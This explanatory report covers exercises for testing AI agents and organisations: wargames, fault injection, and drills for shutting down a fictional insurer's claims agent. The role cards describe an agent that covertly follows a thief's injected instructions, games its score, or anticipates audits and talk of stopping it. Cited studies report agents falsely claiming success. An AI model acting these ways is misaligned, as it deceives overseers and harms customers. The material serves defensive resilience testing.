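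Limits on resources can restrain both the AI player and the game master. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* reviews The Endgame, a game for about 40 people in which three of them play "The AI". Some players were unsure whether "The AI" meant a superintelligence or criminals using a hacked model. The game also had no fixed limits on what a team could do in a turn, so players had to guess what the game master would allow. The reviewer, a game designer, wants a new version to ration computing power, money and talent.

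The same proposal has the AI gain powers until it is virtually unstoppable, on the grounds that an even contest would be a poor model of reality. People who expect runaway AI progress will find this rule realistic, but to anyone else it assumes the point in dispute. Games played under it therefore cannot settle the disagreement.

Having different people play the AI would show which moves come from one person's imagination. A reader of the proposal suggested letting an online crowd play the AI, since a crowd can do much more at once than the people in the room. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recommends running wargames like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough repetitions for statistics. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising and the 30 or more of AI 2027 don't meet that standard because the designers kept developing new versions.

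Language models could make wargames easier to repeat. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a platform on which they play in open-ended wargames. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on a November 2025 game with NATO defense attachés that tested whether an AI system could credibly play a state in an Arctic crisis. But a language model told to play a rogue AI is also acting, probably from many of the same stories that a human player has read. Running many games with the same model would also repeat that model's habits in each one.

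### A colleague who secretly plays the agent

A company that borrows a whole wargame also takes on its plot and roles, and an ordinary company has little use for a team playing the Chinese government. *AGI animals wargame* describes how Sentient Futures, an animal welfare organization, adapted the AI 2027 exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025. The organizers had rewritten the scenario around farming, but their games still ended with the United States and China escalating toward war and animal welfare pushed aside. They would now make players spend more of their moves on animals. One participant also suspected that none of the animal groups had prepared a proper strategy, which left little for the game to test.

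Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity behind Intelligence Rising, has also built Science 2030, a game with a narrower subject. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* describes it as a simulation of the next five years of AI for science. A company can narrow the subject much further, to its own AI agent.

In the scripted exercise at Calder Mutual, the fictional insurer, the claims agent never reacts to what the staff do. To make it react, the organizers can ask one colleague to play the agent in secret. The colleague draws one of four sealed cards, and only the colleague and the umpire see it.

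| Card | What is happening | How the colleague plays the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | A new adjuster is splitting large claims before they reach the agent | Do the job properly and answer questions honestly |
| Faulty | An update makes the agent treat every invoice as a separate claim | Keep making the mistake, with no attempt to hide it |
| Hijacked | A thief has added instructions to the agent | Follow the thief's instructions while appearing normal |
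| Gaming the score | The agent's score rises when it closes claims without staff | Raise the score by any means the agent's permissions allow |

The healthy card matters because players who know the agent is always at fault will switch it off without weighing the backlog a shutdown causes.

Calder's engineers give the player a card listing what the agent can read and do, and the umpire rejects any move outside it. The agent handles 200 claims in half an hour, so on each turn the player writes a rule for the whole batch while the staff choose their next step. The card can also include a weakness, such as having no memory of the previous day. *AGI development role playing game*, a homemade variant of Intelligence Rising, gives every team secret weaknesses as well as goals.

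If the head of claims emails the adjusters to request a sample of recent approvals, and the agent can read that inbox, its player knows a check is coming and can stop splitting claims for an hour. The umpire can use the engineers' list to decide whether the agent has that access, without judging how clever a misaligned AI would be. If the agent can read the messages in which staff discuss stopping it, Calder has found a real weakness, even if the colleague played the AI unconvincingly.

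The player should write down the reason for each move when making it, so that engineers can use the debrief to discard any move that required knowledge or skill the real agent lacks. Avin and colleagues suggest to their players that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 percent chance of happening. This advice would also suit the AI role, as it leaves room for surprises without turning every agent into a mastermind.

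## Injecting faults into running AI systems

A colleague who plays the AI claims agent at Calder Mutual, a fictional insurer, has to guess what the agent would do with a wrong fraud score. Engineers can find out by giving the real agent a wrong score and watching what it does. Chaos engineering adds rules to this kind of fault injection so that the engineers can identify the fault's effects and few customers are harmed.

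### One cycle of a chaos experiment

Engineers begin by choosing a measurement that shows whether the service is working. A video service might count how many films start playing each second. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a statement of the method last updated in 2019, calls the normal level of such a measurement the "steady state". It favors measuring the system's output over its inner workings.

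The engineers then predict that the steady state will hold during a particular fault, such as the loss of a server, and try to disprove this. They inject the fault into a small share of traffic and compare it with an equal share left alone. They decide beforehand how much harm they will accept and stop the experiment if it reaches that limit. If the two groups differ, the engineers repair the weakness and run the experiment again. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, describe repeating this loop until the prediction holds.

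Engineers can inject a fault into a very small share of a system's traffic. In an example from *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments*, a fictional engineer named Alice wants to know whether Netflix can manage without a service called Gallery. For 30 minutes, 0.15 percent of requests go to servers on which every call to Gallery fails, and another 0.15 percent go to a control group on which the calls work. Alice expects normal answers from the control group and successful fallbacks from the group where calls fail.

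The remaining 99.7 percent of requests go to the usual servers, which Alice doesn't use for comparison. Both small groups run on newly created copies. In a later Netflix paper, *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), each copy is 1 percent of the original's size. Since the copies match, a difference between them probably comes from the fault rather than from the servers' age or number.

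Engineers disagree about whether to inject faults into systems that real customers are using. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly favors experimenting on live traffic, because only real use shows how people load the system. Among the practitioners quoted in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, some agree that only live experiments prove a system is resilient. Others would use a realistic copy, or a "shadow" system that receives real requests but sends its answers to no one. Several would accept live experiments if the engineers can contain the fault, which is harder when the system is an agent that pays out money.

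### Why AI strains the method

Comparing a group that has an injected fault with one that doesn't works best when the two would otherwise behave alike, but AI agents often don't. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials in which six models did tasks in simulated settings such as a travel-booking system and a trading interface. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time.

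Kraishan then injected a single fault per trial. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, agents still matched a fault-free run about 60 percent of the time, which is within the ordinary variation. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9 percent. Most of the mismatches would have happened without a fault, so counting them all as damage would overstate the effect of all four faults.

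An AI system can also turn a fault into a fluent wrong answer, which sets off no alarm. When a tool returned an explicit error, Kraishan's agents treated it as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was 20 to 60 percent off, they did so in 58.8 percent. That second figure overstates how often they caught the fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where the tool had worked. Telling the agents to check every result made no measurable difference, though Kraishan tried this on only one pair of models.

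*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap with other agents. On average, they passed 86% to 100% of tests in which a tool failed, but only 42% to 52% of tests in which the tool returned bad data.

Agents' own reports are of little help in detecting failures. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that announce when they finish a task reported success in 75.8 percent of their failures on one benchmark. In the multi-agent systems tested for *MAESTRO* (2026), about three quarters of failures were wrong answers with no error signal.

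*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in Wu's own personal AI assistant, which is made up of about 40 scheduled jobs. A logging bug once put a web error page into the material for a routine digest, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Every automatic test still passed. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents of various kinds that stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. People caught roughly 70 percent of the silent failures by reading the output and thinking it looked wrong.

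Error rates and response times are therefore poor measures of whether an agent is working normally. Engineers need to check whether its decisions are right, which usually takes a person with access to the facts.

### Six kinds of fault

Engineers can often inject faults without changing the agent, by placing a small program between the agent and whatever it communicates with. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can interfere with messages between agents, calls to tools and calls to the model. The table applies the main kinds of fault to Calder, assuming that a second agent reads customers' documents and sends notes to the claims agent.

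| Fault | How to inject it at Calder | Does it raise an error? | What staff might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold back every fraud score for 30 seconds | Only if the wait passes a time limit | Claims piling up before the 4 pm payments |
| Failed tool | Answer each request for a score with "service unavailable" | Yes | An alarm, and probably more referrals |
| Changed data format | Rename the field that holds the score | Usually | Errors, or claims decided without a score |
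| Lost or altered message between agents | Drop the second agent's note, or cut it in half | Often if the note is lost, rarely if it is cut | Approvals that ignore part of the evidence |
| Stale data | Return last month's policy record | No | A payment on a policy the customer has canceled |
| Plausible wrong output | Give one claim another claim's score | No | A file that doesn't fit its score |

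Delaying a message, seemingly the mildest of these faults, can slow a run by more than the delay itself. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, a team of AI agents that writes software, and runs took 59 seconds longer on average. The median increase was 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of that average. Agents vary in how long they take anyway, so some of the extra time may not have come from the delay.

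Most of these faults imitate an AI failure. Altered data can also imitate a security compromise, because the agent can't tell whether a bug or an attacker changed it. Engineers can't create misalignment by breaking a tool, but they can see whether a fault leads the agent to take a bad shortcut, such as inventing the missing score.

### Forty wrong fraud scores a day

Suppose Calder's agent looks up a fraud score from 0 to 100 for each of its 4,000 daily claims and must send any claim that scores 70 or more to staff. One claim in twenty scores that high. The engineers want to know what would happen if the scoring service started mixing up its answers.

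On each of five working days, a program randomly picks two groups of 40 claims that aren't urgent. Each claim in the first group, which makes up 1 percent of the day's claims, gets the score of some other claim. Claims in the second group pass through the same software but keep their true scores, and serve as the control group.

Calder measures normal service by the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong. The share of claims that the agent sends to staff, usually 15 percent, wouldn't reveal this fault. If the agent accepts every score, the mix-up hides the warning on about two suspicious claims a day and puts a warning on about two honest ones, so the number of referrals stays the same. Calder predicts that the agent will notice when a score doesn't fit the rest of the file, and that it will decide claims with swapped scores wrongly no more often than other claims.

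Reviewers decide the right answer for each claim. They see the claim's true score but not the score the agent saw, so they can't tell the two groups apart. Calder pays none of the 80 claims until a reviewer has signed it. At the usual pace of 15 claims a day each, this takes more than five people, and the regular adjusters already have all the work they can handle. This review, which protects the customers, is probably the most expensive part of the experiment.

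The engineers write down their stopping rule before Monday. They will end the experiment at once if a claim from either group reaches the 4 pm payment batch without a signature, if a swapped score appears on any claim outside the chosen 40, or if the agent makes ten wrong decisions in the faulted group in one day. Claims still unsigned at 3:30 wait for the next day's batch. One engineer on each shift can switch off the fault without asking anybody.

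If the agent normally gets 2 claims in 40 wrong and treats every score as correct, the faulted group would have five or six wrong decisions a day. A difference of 2 against 5 on a single day could easily be chance. After five days, the totals would be about 10 and 27 out of 200 claims in each group, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 300 times. Calder therefore needs a week to measure this fault, whereas a dead server would show up in minutes.

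The engineers also measure how long the staff take to report the fault, from the first swapped score on Monday until somebody outside the experiment says that the scores look wrong. The adjusters' main clue is an honest claim that arrives with a high score and nothing suspicious in the file. Eight or nine such files would reach the 40 adjusters during the week, so hardly anyone would see more than one. If nobody has reported a problem by Friday evening, the engineers record "more than five days".

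Calder shouldn't take that as the time its staff would need in a real mix-up. If every score were wrong, each adjuster would see about four puzzling files a day, and someone might well report the problem on Monday. Until then, the agent would approve about 170 suspicious claims a day. Limiting the fault to 1 percent of claims protects customers, but it also hides the fault from the staff whose alertness Calder wants to measure. To time them fairly, Calder needs to inject a bigger fault where it can't hurt anyone.

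### What the benchmark experiments found

Researchers have injected faults on a much larger scale in benchmarks, where failures don't affect customers. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) ran two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, 1,280 times on tasks such as booking a flight or processing a return. Gupta repeated tasks, reworded the requests and made tools fail. Rewording and distracting details cut success from 96.9 to 88.1 percent. Among the faults, success was lowest with rate limits (a service refusing requests that come too quickly), at 75 of 80 runs, compared with 79 of 80 for timeouts, though a repeat could easily reverse that order. A simple agent recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered, while one designed to reflect on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52.

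AgentChaos interferes with the model's replies before they reach the rest of the agent system. Its project page lists 65 faults and gives results for five agent systems and four models. The score of MapCoder, in which each agent passes its work to the next, fell the most, by 46 to 49 percentage points on a programming test. Cutting replies short caused larger drops than any other fault, and attempts to diagnose it were right only 4.3 percent of the time.

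The project's developers conclude that a system's structure determines how robust it is, and that the ranking of systems is the same for every model. Their figures support only part of this. MapCoder was the least robust system with all four models, but a system in which agents debate one another was the second least robust of four with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the most robust of the same four with GPT-5.2.

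Structure also mattered more than the model in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which disturbed messages between agents in an experiment of more than 29,000 runs covering 100 tasks. When the agents worked in a single line or under a supervisor, about 3 percent of the runs with faults succeeded. Adding a direct route from the agent that gathers evidence to the one that decides raised this to 53 percent. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because the extra route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. The result is still useful to designers, since an agent can cope with a lost message if the information also reaches it another way.

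Of the 8,335 failures that Zhou and colleagues could check for an immediate sign of trouble, 20.7 percent had none. The share rose to 76.2 percent when a message arrived with parts missing. It was zero when the final handover of evidence never arrived, presumably because an agent waiting for a message will detect its absence but may accept an incomplete one. Some of these failures were mild, such as one in which the final answer was correct and only the required evidence was incomplete.

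The most harmful fault also depended on the task. With the extra route in place, altered content ruined 99.6 percent of the shopping runs and 3.1 percent of the programming runs. Missing content ruined 53 percent of the shopping runs and all the programming runs. So an insurer can't use someone else's benchmark to determine which faults would harm its own system most.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to inject faults in realistic proportions. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI to tools, and used a language model to sort the reported failures. About 71 percent were explicit errors, and 19 percent were wrong or malformed content with no error message. In an experiment of 1,350 runs, faults in these proportions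 cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

People are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that passes, so Iannillo and colleagues call their mixture of faults a stress profile. The scoring by an AI judge also had a weakness. One agent did every unit conversion from memory instead of using its conversion tool, and still scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

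### Larger models were not sturdier

Iannillo and colleagues ran the same tests on two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. With faults injected, the smaller model completed 95.6 percent of its tasks and the larger one 91.1 percent. The larger model did not retain a greater share of its fault-free score, although the results are uncertain enough that it could have a modest advantage. Eighteen of its 20 unfinished runs hit the time limit, so it may have been slower on the same consumer hardware. When it finished, its answers were slightly better than the smaller model's.

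Other results support this. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, changing the model rescued between 0.2 and 4.5 percent of failed runs, while switching to the layout with the extra route rescued 19.3 to 27 percent. Gupta paid 82 times as much to run GPT-4o as Gemini 2.0 Flash and got about the same reliability. Kraishan compared "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, but recovered at about the same rate.

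These studies compared few models and included none of the strongest from late 2026, so they can't rule out that a more capable model would sometimes help. But they give organizations no reason to expect that a newer model will fix a fragile workflow.

Changing how an agent receives error messages may be cheaper than using a new model. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) varied where an error message appears in the agent's conversation. When software repeated the error in a new message with a sentence of advice, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones. The same method brought no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks, which include wrong values as well as visible errors.

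### From a benchmark to a game day

These benchmark studies had no on-call staff, and no one had to explain the fault to the next shift. To turn a fault into an organizational exercise, the organizers have to let it set off the real alarms and reach the people on duty, who then work out what is wrong without being told.

Google has injected faults into ordinary software for many years. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, its engineers founded Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, in 2006 and began with role-playing exercises. The program grew into a company-wide event lasting several days. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an inside account, describes engineers taking down live systems while the organizers kept leaders and key experts from helping.

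Many of the problems they found concerned people and procedures. In one simulated earthquake, other offices had to take over emergency calls from headquarters, but redirecting the alerts depended on a system that was down in the simulation. The first time Google tested its emergency communications plan, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. At the next drill, more than 100 people tried to join, but the line could hold only 40. During a simulated power cut, a data center needed diesel for its generators, and nobody there knew where to find the procedure for emergency spending, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

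Calder could rehearse its mix-up of fraud scores in the same way. The organizers would replay an old day's claims on a copy of the claims system, with every score wrong and no payments sent. Twenty adjusters and the on-call engineer would know that it's a game day but not what is broken, and the usual alarms would go to the usual phones. The person who built the scoring service would have to stay out of the exercise, because they may be unavailable during a real mix-up. The session would run across a shift change so that observers can hear what the outgoing team tells the incoming one.

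In the debrief, the organizers compare the record of injected faults with the staff's notes. They look for when someone first opened an odd file, when that person told somebody else, and when anyone first suspected the scores. The delays will probably be shorter than in real life because the staff expected trouble.

The engineers can also practice diagnosis. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injected faults into five agent systems and removed every label that revealed the fault from the logs. A diagnosis method then had to identify the fault and locate it. Calder's engineers could try to do the same with their own logs before hearing the answer. The organizers would first have to check the logs for labels. For example, the tool built by Iannillo and colleagues marks each false response so that nobody mistakes it for a real one, and that mark would reveal the injected fault to the engineers.

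Alarms need the same kind of test. Wu discovered that 67 automatic checks had been running on empty text for months, so they could not have found anything. Wu now deliberately breaks the system to prove that each check works. In a review of 15 incidents, the checks had prevented none but could block 87 percent from recurring. A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), describes an automatic observer that looks for the plausible but false output people had been catching by eye. Fixed rules filter the material before an AI judge examines it. The observer was also tested by sabotage.

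Published accounts of game days on AI agents are hard to find, but Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends holding them. Its *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises companies with AI agents to inject faults at least monthly and hold a game day every quarter. It also advises them to write down beforehand which fallback should start, how much loss of service is acceptable and how long recovery should take.

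The MIT PSAS talk *The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) describes experiments on a conversational agent connected to a bank's systems. One adds five seconds to each call to the bank under heavy traffic. It counts as a failure if the customer is told of a timeout and the bank hasn't processed the transaction. The experiments run before release, in a controlled copy of the system. Wu comes closest to reporting practice on a live agent, but is the system's only human operator, so there is no handover to observe. Larger companies may be holding game days on their agents without publishing the results, since a good game day exposes weaknesses.

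### When a fault could hurt someone

Google's DiRT exercises have caused accidental outages and some lost revenue despite strict precautions. Specialists from several teams review every test, each test needs a plan for undoing it, and a command center monitors all tests in progress. Google also exempts services that it already knows would fail, because an outage would teach it nothing.

*Principles of Chaos Engineering* allows for "some short-term negative impact" on customers as long as the engineers contain it. That is easy to accept when the worst outcome is a film that won't start, but a Calder customer whose honest claim is delayed a day by a false fraud warning has been harmed by an experiment they never agreed to. Live faults seem defensible only when the harm is small and staff can quickly notice it and undo it.

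An injected fault can cause harm that is hard to undo when the agent acts on it. As Woo and colleagues caution, a timeout doesn't prove that an action failed. If Calder's engineers inject a false timeout just after the agent has ordered a payment, the agent may order it again, and the customer gets the money twice. The engineers should inject the timeout before the order goes out or use a dummy payment system.

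False data can also remain after the experiment ends. Kraishan's software changed only the value the agent saw and left the underlying records correct. Calder should do the same, then clear the swapped scores from the agent's memory and mark the affected claims so that nobody later uses them to train a fraud detector.

In medicine, faults are safer to inject into a simulator than into a live system. *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* describes how researchers reviewed almost 1,500 accident reports about a surgical robot, identified three common kinds of hazard and recreated them by injecting faults into the control software of a training robot. Surgeons practiced their responses without putting patients at risk. A similar exercise for an AI system that advises doctors could use old patient records. Having a doctor check each live answer would not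 protect patients enough from deliberate errors, because the doctor may have nothing to compare a plausible wrong dose with. Calder's reviewers, by contrast, can see the true fraud score.

AWS advises running agent experiments outside production, but *Weathering the Unexpected* warns that test systems can be set up quite differently from live ones, which makes the results less realistic. Calder could test the full mix-up of fraud scores by replaying old claims, and keep its live experiments for faults like a score that arrives 30 seconds late. The live experiments would test the real connections and alarms, and at worst a few customers would wait slightly longer.

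## Rehearsing shutdown and work without the AI

The most drastic fault an organization can inject is shutting the AI down. At Calder Mutual, an engineer could do this with one command, and about 3,400 claims would be waiting by evening. A shutdown drill tests whether the command stops everything it should and how much of the work staff can keep up without the AI.

### Four ways to stop

"Turn it off" can mean at least four things. Staff can stop the model, so that no copy of it answers any request. They can revoke an agent's access, which leaves the model running but without the logins and permissions it uses to act. They can also return to an earlier version, which keeps the agent working on older software, or switch to another company's model.

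The right kind of shutdown depends on the cause, so a drill should make the team say exactly which kind it is ordering. Otherwise the engineer may cancel a login while the head of claims believes the whole model is off.

Organizations can use four measurements to compare drills. Time to decide runs from the first report of trouble to a stop order from someone authorized to give it. Time to stop runs from that order to the agent's last action, which may come well after the screen shows "off" because some logins stay valid for a while after staff cancel them. The third measurement is the share of work that the fallback completes correctly, and the fourth is the backlog when normal service returns.

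The table gives invented targets for Calder's 4,000 claims a day. It assumes that the agent is off while staff switch versions or suppliers.

| Action | Who orders it, and time to decide | When it counts as done, and time to stop | Claims decided meanwhile | Claims waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's power to approve | Duty manager, 10 minutes | The payment system refuses a test approval, 5 minutes | 1,000 a day (25%), because the agent still sorts files for the adjusters | 3,000 after one day |
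| Stop the model | Head of claims, 20 minutes | No copy answers a test request, 15 minutes | 600 a day (15%) | 3,400 after one day |
| Return to an earlier version | Head of claims, 1 hour | Every live request goes to the older version, 2 hours | 15% during the switch | 680 after the switch |
| Change supplier | Chief executive, 1 day | The old supplier's logins no longer work, 3 days | 15% during the switch, then 65% until engineers adapt the instructions | 10,200 after the switch |

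Recovery time depends on the kind of claims waiting, not just the number. If the adjusters spend a two-day stop on their usual large claims, the 6,800 left over are small ones that the agent can clear soon after it returns. If managers move the adjusters to urgent small claims, up to 1,200 large ones will wait for adjusters who already have a full workload. If overtime let them handle 60 extra claims a day, clearing all 1,200 would take 20 working days.

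### From the order to the evidence

The drill can start with an ambiguous report, such as Calder's nearly empty referral queue. The facilitator starts a clock and waits for somebody to give an order. If the duty engineer spends 40 minutes looking for the head of claims, Calder has already found a delay to fix.

It seems sensible to let fairly junior staff stop an agent but require a senior manager to restart it. A mistaken stop at Calder causes a delay, while a mistaken restart can send out money that is never recovered. This rule doesn't suit every system. Switching off an AI that monitors patients can do harm within minutes, so a hospital might let junior staff order only a partial stop.

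The team then has to find everything the order covers. Besides the live agent, Calder may have a test copy, a copy that a contractor set up in the spring, and separate logins for email, claims and payments. A few days before the drill, an organizer can start an extra copy under a spare login and see whether anyone finds it.

Some agents won't be on any list. pwn.watch's *Major U.S. banks detect unauthorized third-party AI agents inside customer accounts*, a summary of an Axios report, describes banks such as JPMorgan and Wells Fargo detecting outside agents that mostly log in with the customer's own credentials. If a bank can't tell such an agent from the customer, blocking the agent also blocks the customer.

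A company can also depend on models inside its vendors' tools. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to ask which models those tools use and whether the vendors have tested fallbacks. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* suggests ranking each known system by its importance to the business, how independently it acts, how easily staff can reverse its actions and how heavily it depends on one model. In a drill, the team can rank the systems before turning off the AI, then check the ranking against the complaints that follow.

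Staff should preserve evidence before anyone cancels an account, since canceling may also cut off access to the supplier's logs. The supplier may not keep those logs for long in any case. For one of its 2026 models, the AI developer Anthropic required customer data to be retained for 30 days, so a customer who starts investigating more than 30 days after an incident may have only its own records. The drill should include making a real request for the logs and timing the reply.

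### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, many organizations had to find out how they would work without a particular model. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1.

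The withdrawal was an easy test of customers' dependence on one supplier. Gartner points out that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which limited the immediate impact. Anthropic's older models kept working, so customers could go back to whatever they had used on Monday. Anthropic apologized for the disruption, but there is little public record of harm to particular customers, and analysts wrote mostly about what companies should do next time. An order covering all of a supplier's models, after customers had spent six months building on them, would be much more disruptive. If Calder had lost its agent for the same period and had no fallback, it would have had about 40,800 claims waiting after twelve weekdays.

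The most detailed account of a fallback comes from a developer who didn't have to switch models. In *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, Kondratiuk describes spending Saturday morning running an important daily workflow on another company's model. The workflow breaks a specification into engineering tasks. The first result was vague and unstructured because the prompt left out details that the usual model filled in by itself. Rewriting the prompt took about twenty minutes.

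The other fault was harder to see. One step used a tool to fetch live data, but the backup model called tools in a different format, so the call did nothing and raised no error. The output looked plausible but contained stale data, and Kondratiuk noticed only because the morning had been set aside to look for problems. One run by one person can't show how common this fault is, but it resembles the silent errors that researchers found when they injected faults into agents.

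Afterward Kondratiuk wrote a one-page list of workflows that records which model each one uses, whether it must keep running through the day, and when somebody last tested its fallback. The post cites an IBM finding that 88 percent of enterprises lack a complete inventory of their AI. With such a list, a team can spend the first hour of an outage moving work instead of finding out what has stopped.

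Gartner warns against relying on a supplier's automatic switch to a weaker model. It expects some work to "fail back" to people because only the strongest model could do it. Those people need to know beforehand that they will have to take over the work.

Restarting after the withdrawal involved changing the safeguards and restoring access in stages. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and says that government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. A set of US organizations got Mythos 5 back first, and many Fable 5 subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it until July 7.

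The new filter also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests and passes them to an older model. The restored system therefore behaved a little differently from the one customers had lost, and any tests they had run before June 12 were out of date.

Calder should set its own conditions for a restart before it needs them. It could require the team to replay the claims that caused the trouble, show that the payment system now enforces the $5,000 limit by itself, and stop the agent again within the target time. It could then give the agent 5 percent of claims on the first day and have staff check every approval. Checking about 170 approvals would occupy more than eleven of the 40 adjusters at their usual pace, so even a cautious restart would add to the backlog.

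### Hospitals and the question of lost skill

Hospitals already run downtime drills, in which staff lose access to the electronic patient record and switch to paper forms and printed medication lists. Few if any hospitals have published an account of a drill in which staff also lose an AI tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It proposes scheduled "AI-off practice", meaning periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled.

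They were responding to a Polish study of whether doctors get worse at finding growths in the bowel once they are used to AI. In late 2021, four endoscopy centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the software's help. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

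*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results for the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterward, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648.

The drop may reflect lost skill, but other explanations are possible. The two groups came from different months, so the season or the mix of patients may have mattered, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. But the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised the detection rate. However, doctors found advanced adenomas about equally often in both periods.

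Van de Sande and colleagues call the effect "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practice less at what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other things. They say this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of such skill loss only in the Polish study.

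A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before, 26.7 percent with AI and 27.2 percent afterward. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

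Both results could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish result is more relevant to planning a shutdown, because an outage takes the AI away from people who were using it until recently.

A single drill is far too small to measure such a loss. A hospital would need roughly 800 examinations in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. It would have to track results with and without AI separately over months, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. Practicing without AI in the meantime may do patients little harm. Zhou's own unit saw no significant benefit from AI in a three-month trial and stopped using it, although Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which AI raised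 detection from 36.7 to 44.7 percent.

A short drill can measure how a hospital copes without an AI tool. Suppose the tool moves scans with suspected brain bleeding to the top of the radiologists' list. The organizers hide its ranking for two hours, but one senior radiologist can still see it and steps in if an urgent scan waits more than ten minutes. Observers time how long someone takes to notice that the scans are in order of arrival and to start phoning departments about urgent patients. They also record what share of scans the radiologists read within the usual time and how many are unread when the ranking returns.

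### Banks and the call for AI stress tests

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to start AI-specific stress tests. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee had found that neither regulator ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, and it wanted firms to be ready for market shocks triggered by automated systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) adds that no major AI or cloud provider had come under a 2024 regime for overseeing critical suppliers.

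The committee published the regulators' replies on April 16 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In the Bank of England's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened and agreed that stress tests are valuable. The Bank was analyzing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and markets, working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests, and studying whether AI trading agents might all act alike in a crisis. An industry group that the Bank helps lead had also published two scenarios in which attackers use AI.

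The letter doesn't name a completed AI-specific exercise, and there is little public sign of one since. Breeden had reason to go slowly, because evidence suggested that financial firms weren't yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, although she expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly. But a shutdown drill is easiest before a bank depends on the AI, while the people who used to do the work are still there.

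A market stress test can show how much money a bank might lose when prices fall, but a shutdown drill can show whether the bank can process wages with its AI switched off.

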